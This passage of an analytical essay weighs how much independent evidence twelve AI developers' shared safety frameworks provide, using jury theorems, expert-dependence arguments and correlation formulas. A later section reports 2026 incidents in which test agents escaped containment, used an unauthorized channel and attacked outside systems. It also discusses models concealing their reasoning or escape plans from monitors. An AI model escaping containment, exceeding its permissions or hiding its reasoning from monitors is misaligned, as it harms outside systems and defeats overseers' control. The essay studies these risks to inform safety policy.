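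Pressure is most visible in China. Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent closed or weakened models around the time the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on dangerous cyber tools. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 two months earlier. Analysts already expected new rules by then, but the model's hacking ability was also a good reason to wait. DeepSeek's December policy reflects both pressure and borrowing, because it appeared after the ministry's proposal and refers to categories from the Shanghai framework.

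In all five groups, developers judge their own models. This is the only feature that all the groups share, and it probably comes from the origin of the frameworks. METR designed its concept as a first step for worried companies to take on their own, and said it was no substitute for regulation. Other companies adopted a rule meant for a time without regulators, and laws in Europe and California then left them to choose their own thresholds.

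## How much agreement counts as evidence for the right gate

Twelve developers have adopted the same kind of safety framework. Their agreement would be good evidence for it if each had worked it out alone, but it is weaker evidence because many of them borrowed from METR, Anthropic or one another. We can use probability theory to estimate roughly how much weaker.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters' errors must be independent of each other. If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

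If eleven developers vote independently on whether a model is safe to publish, and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. That falls to about 25 percent if each developer is right only 40 percent of the time. Agreement therefore supports a conclusion only if the people who agree have some skill at judging the question. Developers can show such skill in cybersecurity, where they can check whether an attack works. It is much harder to show for biological catastrophes, because there is almost no record to check a judgment against.

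Independence is also hard to achieve. Developers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they use the same evidence. Suppose they all rely on one test, which is sound 80 percent of the time. Each developer is right 70 percent of the time when the test is sound and 20 percent of the time when it is misleading. Each is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but adding more developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

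| Number of developers | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The test is sound 80 percent of the time, so the majority can't be right more often than that, however many developers join.

Sharing a test matters even more when everyone agrees. If all eleven developers give the same answer, it is right 99 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 48 percent of the time when they share the test. The figure drops because all eleven are wrong in about 9 percent of the cases where the test misleads them, but right in only 2 percent of the cases where it is sound. Other numbers would give a different result, but complete agreement can be a sign that everyone has made the same mistake.

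In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used SecureBio's written virology questions before adding biological safeguards. A later laboratory trial gave reason to trust such questions less.

The theorem also requires a correct answer. Once people agree on what counts as harm, it is a factual question whether testing a model before release would prevent more harm than it causes. But how much risk of a pandemic is tolerable depends partly on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that voters may not be answering the same question. If one developer chooses a threshold to protect the public and another chooses the same threshold to satisfy a regulator, they have not cast two votes for the same answer. The theorem therefore applies better to whether developers should test a model before release than to where they should set the threshold.

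### Followers and independent judges

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a person with no specialist knowledge should choose between experts who disagree. He argued that siding with the larger group is not always justified, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right.

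A follower's agreement is evidence that the leader is right only if the follower would be less likely to agree if the leader were wrong. Even a follower who agrees only 40 percent of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same for good ideas and bad ones.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the odds that a certain rule is right are 1 to 4, or 20 percent, before anyone endorses it. Three developers then endorse it, and each would be three times as likely to do so if the rule were right. An independent endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by three:

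- Three independent endorsements: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or 87 percent
- One endorsement and two copies of it: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 43 percent

If two of the developers only copied the other, the rule is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Many real cases fall between these. Suppose the two later developers study the original reasons and would adopt a right rule 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 60 percent of the time. Each of their endorsements then multiplies the odds that the rule is right by 1.5, and the probability rises to 63 percent.

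Goldman describes two ways an expert's agreement with another expert can add evidence. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can examine the other's reasons, look for objections and find that they fail. OpenAI arguably took a separate route, since it had thought about dangerous releases since GPT-2. For most later frameworks, the published text does not show whether the company examined the reasons for the design or just adopted it. Changes to the design are some evidence that a company examined it. When Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, for example, it must have considered which dangers a framework should cover. A company could fill in METR's template without considering that question.

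A small group can also outweigh a large one if its members reached their views more independently. Goldman writes that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a novice to side with the creationists, because he assumes they depend more on their leaders' opinions. Similarly, a few critics who independently came to doubt capability gates could outweigh a dozen frameworks with one origin. But the critics also borrow from each other. For example, Commey takes the argument about an open model's substitutes from Kapoor, Bommasani and others.

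### What twelve sources are worth

Developers' errors may be partly related without anyone having simply copied. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that all the estimates are equally precise, and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, written ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. The number of independent sources that *n* such sources are worth is:

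n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/m, and the average of *n* estimates with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| Correlation (ρ) | What 12 sources are worth | The most any number could be worth |
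|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.5, twelve sources provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and the twelfth adds only about a hundredth of an independent source. If each developer's estimate of the harm from a release is typically wrong by $100 million, averaging twelve independent estimates would reduce the typical error to $29 million, but averaging twelve estimates with this correlation would reduce it only to $74 million.

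The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring ρ for AI developers would require many judgments that outsiders could later mark right or wrong, and no such record exists for catastrophic risks.

The correlation probably also differs between parts of a gate. It may be high for biology thresholds, which the companies discussed through the Frontier Model Forum and assessed with some of the same tests. It may be lower for the decisions to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had a written cyber threshold and Anthropic did not, and each company had evidence from its own model. Two decisions with a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 1.7 independent sources, nearly as many as twelve documents with a correlation of 0.5.

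### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging estimates reduces random errors because some are too high and others too low. It doesn't remove the bias when people tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that publishing a model would do $50 million more harm than good. Developers would each profit from the release, and on average they underestimate the harm by $60 million, so their average estimate is a net benefit of $10 million. Asking a hundred more developers with the same bias would make the average more precise but leave it about $60 million too high.

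AI developers make money by selling their models, so they have reason to prefer a threshold that their next model can stay under, or one that lets them sell it with filters they already have. Goldman notes that interests can distort even sincere opinions, and that a bias throughout a field is especially hard for an outsider to detect, because the experts he might ask for a second opinion share it.

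A 1999 study compared research reports on new cancer drugs by funding source. Reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those with drug company funding. Companies may have chosen to fund the more promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a patient who judged the drugs by counting favorable company-funded reports would probably think too well of them.

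Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio do not sell the models, so their agreement helps correct for the companies' commercial interest. But they specialize in testing, and may therefore overrate rules that rely on tests. People who join such organizations because they fear a catastrophe may also favor stricter thresholds. If so, their bias about how strict a gate should be is opposite to the companies' bias, but both groups could still overrate gates that rely on tests.

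Readers can allow for a known bias by giving more weight to statements that go against it. For example, a developer that wants to release its models might call a safe model safe 95 percent of the time and a dangerous model safe 70 percent of the time. A verdict of "safe" would then raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only about 1.4 (95/70), while a verdict of "dangerous" would raise the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of six (30/5).

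For this reason, OpenAI's September 1 declaration that Astra met the Critical threshold is stronger evidence than its judgment that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The declaration would be weaker evidence if a reputation for danger helped to sell the model, as sceptics said of Mythos Preview.

### Informed copying and agreement between opponents

Some philosophers think Goldman is too dismissive of people who follow others. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number is often a bad idea. But he argues that the principle behind Goldman's case, that dependent opinions add nothing, is not true in general.

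Copying can be evidence if the copier is good at choosing whom to copy. If a company compares two frameworks and picks the better one 70 percent of the time, its choice multiplies the odds that the chosen framework is better by 7/3, or about 2.3, even if the company writes none of the text itself. But the choice is evidence only about points on which the frameworks differ. If both use capability thresholds, it doesn't show whether capability is the right thing to measure.

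Discussion can also make opinions both better and less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who deliberate share their sources, so each person judges from more information but the group becomes less diverse. When six members of the Frontier Model Forum settled on similar biology thresholds, each may have benefited from the others' experts. Outsiders should then count the result as fewer than six opinions, but possibly better ones. If each company had written down its view before the discussion, outsiders could have judged how much the companies already agreed.

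Experience with a rule can provide further evidence. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, after more than two years of using one, it kept a biology threshold for people with basic technical training, which suggests it still found the threshold useful. It also dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but that is weaker evidence against pausing because Anthropic had a commercial interest in being free to continue.

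Agreement counts for more when it comes from people with opposing interests, because they are unlikely to share a bias. The heads of the leading AI companies do quarrel. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had argued that humans must keep control over the direction of AI, and had criticized Anthropic's position on how much authority to give AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the charge that his company supported giving up human control "absurd". But he said one area where AI autonomy may need limits is AI systems that help build more capable versions of themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), partly because AI was beginning to drive its own development.

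This agreement is some evidence, since neither company has a reason to flatter the other. But both sell leading models and might gain from requirements that smaller companies would struggle to meet. Their views on pacing AI development were also not entirely separate. In July, Pachocki and Amodei had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter with signatures from 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

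DeepSeek is a better example of an actor with a reason to oppose a gate, because it built its reputation on publishing weights. Yet its December policy allows it to withhold them. The policy would be stronger evidence for a gate if China's Ministry of Commerce had not already proposed export restrictions.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Events can also test a design that many companies share. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. In all these cases the harm came from testing that took place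 before a release or was unconnected to one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

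A release gate puts testing between training and release, which makes sense only if testing is much safer than release. A good test of cyber abilities can itself be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into a well-protected system, a developer has to give it hacking tools, weaken its refusals and let it keep trying. These steps make the test more informative, but they also make an escape more serious. OpenAI was able to switch off its agents, but doing so could not undo the intrusion.

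Many of the companies had considered the dangers a model could pose before release. Eight of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's 2025 text required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. Google had thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Naver and xAI listed loss of control among their concerns.

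But these conditions mostly applied only after a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did not announce until August 7, weeks after the attack, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it declared that the model met the threshold only on September 1. So nothing had triggered the stricter requirement in July. The threshold may have been too high, or OpenAI may have assessed the model too late. Capability may also be the wrong trigger for this kind of danger. Pachocki writes that the agents respected the limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of scope. A test of hacking ability would not have shown which limits they would respect.

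The nine elements that METR compared do not include containing a model during testing, though an individual framework may cover it under another heading. Eleven companies had rules on securing model weights, but these mainly concern preventing theft rather than containing an agent. Such a common gap would be surprising if the frameworks were largely independent, but less so if the companies drew on the same few sources, all of which concentrated on what outsiders might do with a model.

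Four companies' models attacked outside systems, but these incidents, too, are not independent failures if the companies train and test their models in similar ways. Pachocki describes two widely used methods of teaching a model to behave well, and a weakness in each. Rewarding good behavior works less reliably in situations unlike those in training. Teaching from examples of good conduct can fail when further training pushes the model to achieve very hard goals, because the model may learn to justify whatever helps it reach them. He thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model.

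The incidents count only against the assumption that a developer can wait until release to apply its strictest precautions. They don't suggest that a developer should release models without testing them, since releasing these models untested would have given many more people access to the same agents.

### Gates on training

Some proposals would move the gate to an earlier stage. Pachocki wants to turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wants developers to build up safety cases for more capable systems, meaning structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer required to make a safety case must give good reasons to think the next step is safe before taking it, whereas a capability threshold usually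 lets it continue until it finds signs of danger.

A safety case for training is hard to write because the model does not exist yet. The developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models, and Pachocki admits that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

Independence matters here too. Suppose a test environment fails to contain a model one time in 20, and monitoring misses an escape attempt one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in 200. But a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to hide its plans. In the worst case, monitoring fails whenever containment does, so both fail one time in 20, and a developer that multiplied the two figures would understate the risk tenfold.

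On November 22, Pachocki made a more specific proposal in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that his example of a milestone was a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He had written in September that OpenAI could rely on such systems less and less, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down.

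Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

- loss = average of −ln(p)
- perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A lower loss means better predictions. Exame reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent, though he does not know what they would be. He does not propose that range as the limit.

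Given the testing incidents, one clear advantage of perplexity is that a developer can calculate it during training without giving the model tools or asking it to attack anything. The developer could therefore stop before running a dangerous test.

But perplexity alone is a poor measure of danger. A model that predicts text well may refuse to help an attacker, and one with a worse score may do harm if it has the right tools. Exame also notes that companies use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its first-stage score. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous agent. Pachocki therefore recommends combining perplexity with other measurements.

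According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, and he did not settle who would verify that companies were complying. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that Altman endorsed the idea and called on developers to agree on how to evaluate models and to challenge safety cases by the time models are first used. But Altman runs the company where Pachocki works, so his support adds little independent evidence that the proposal is right. It matters more as a sign that OpenAI might follow such a rule.

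Business Today reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, and that some employees at both companies want to stop training new models altogether.

Pachocki thinks the need for defense is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Developers may need better models to repair software and stop rogue agents, and a limit that only careful companies obeyed would leave defenders with weaker tools than some attackers have. He does not think this justifies racing ahead regardless of the consequences.

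A common limit that everyone obeyed would prevent the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. But if the limit were too high, every developer could make the same mistake. One way to reduce that risk is to collect separate estimates from developers, governments and critics before they discuss the limit, and then combine the estimates.

Governments could bring different interests to such a process. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. But Business Standard points out that many governments depend on the companies for information about what their models can do. If a hundred governments relied on the same companies' test results, their agreement would add much less evidence than a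 hundred independent judgments.
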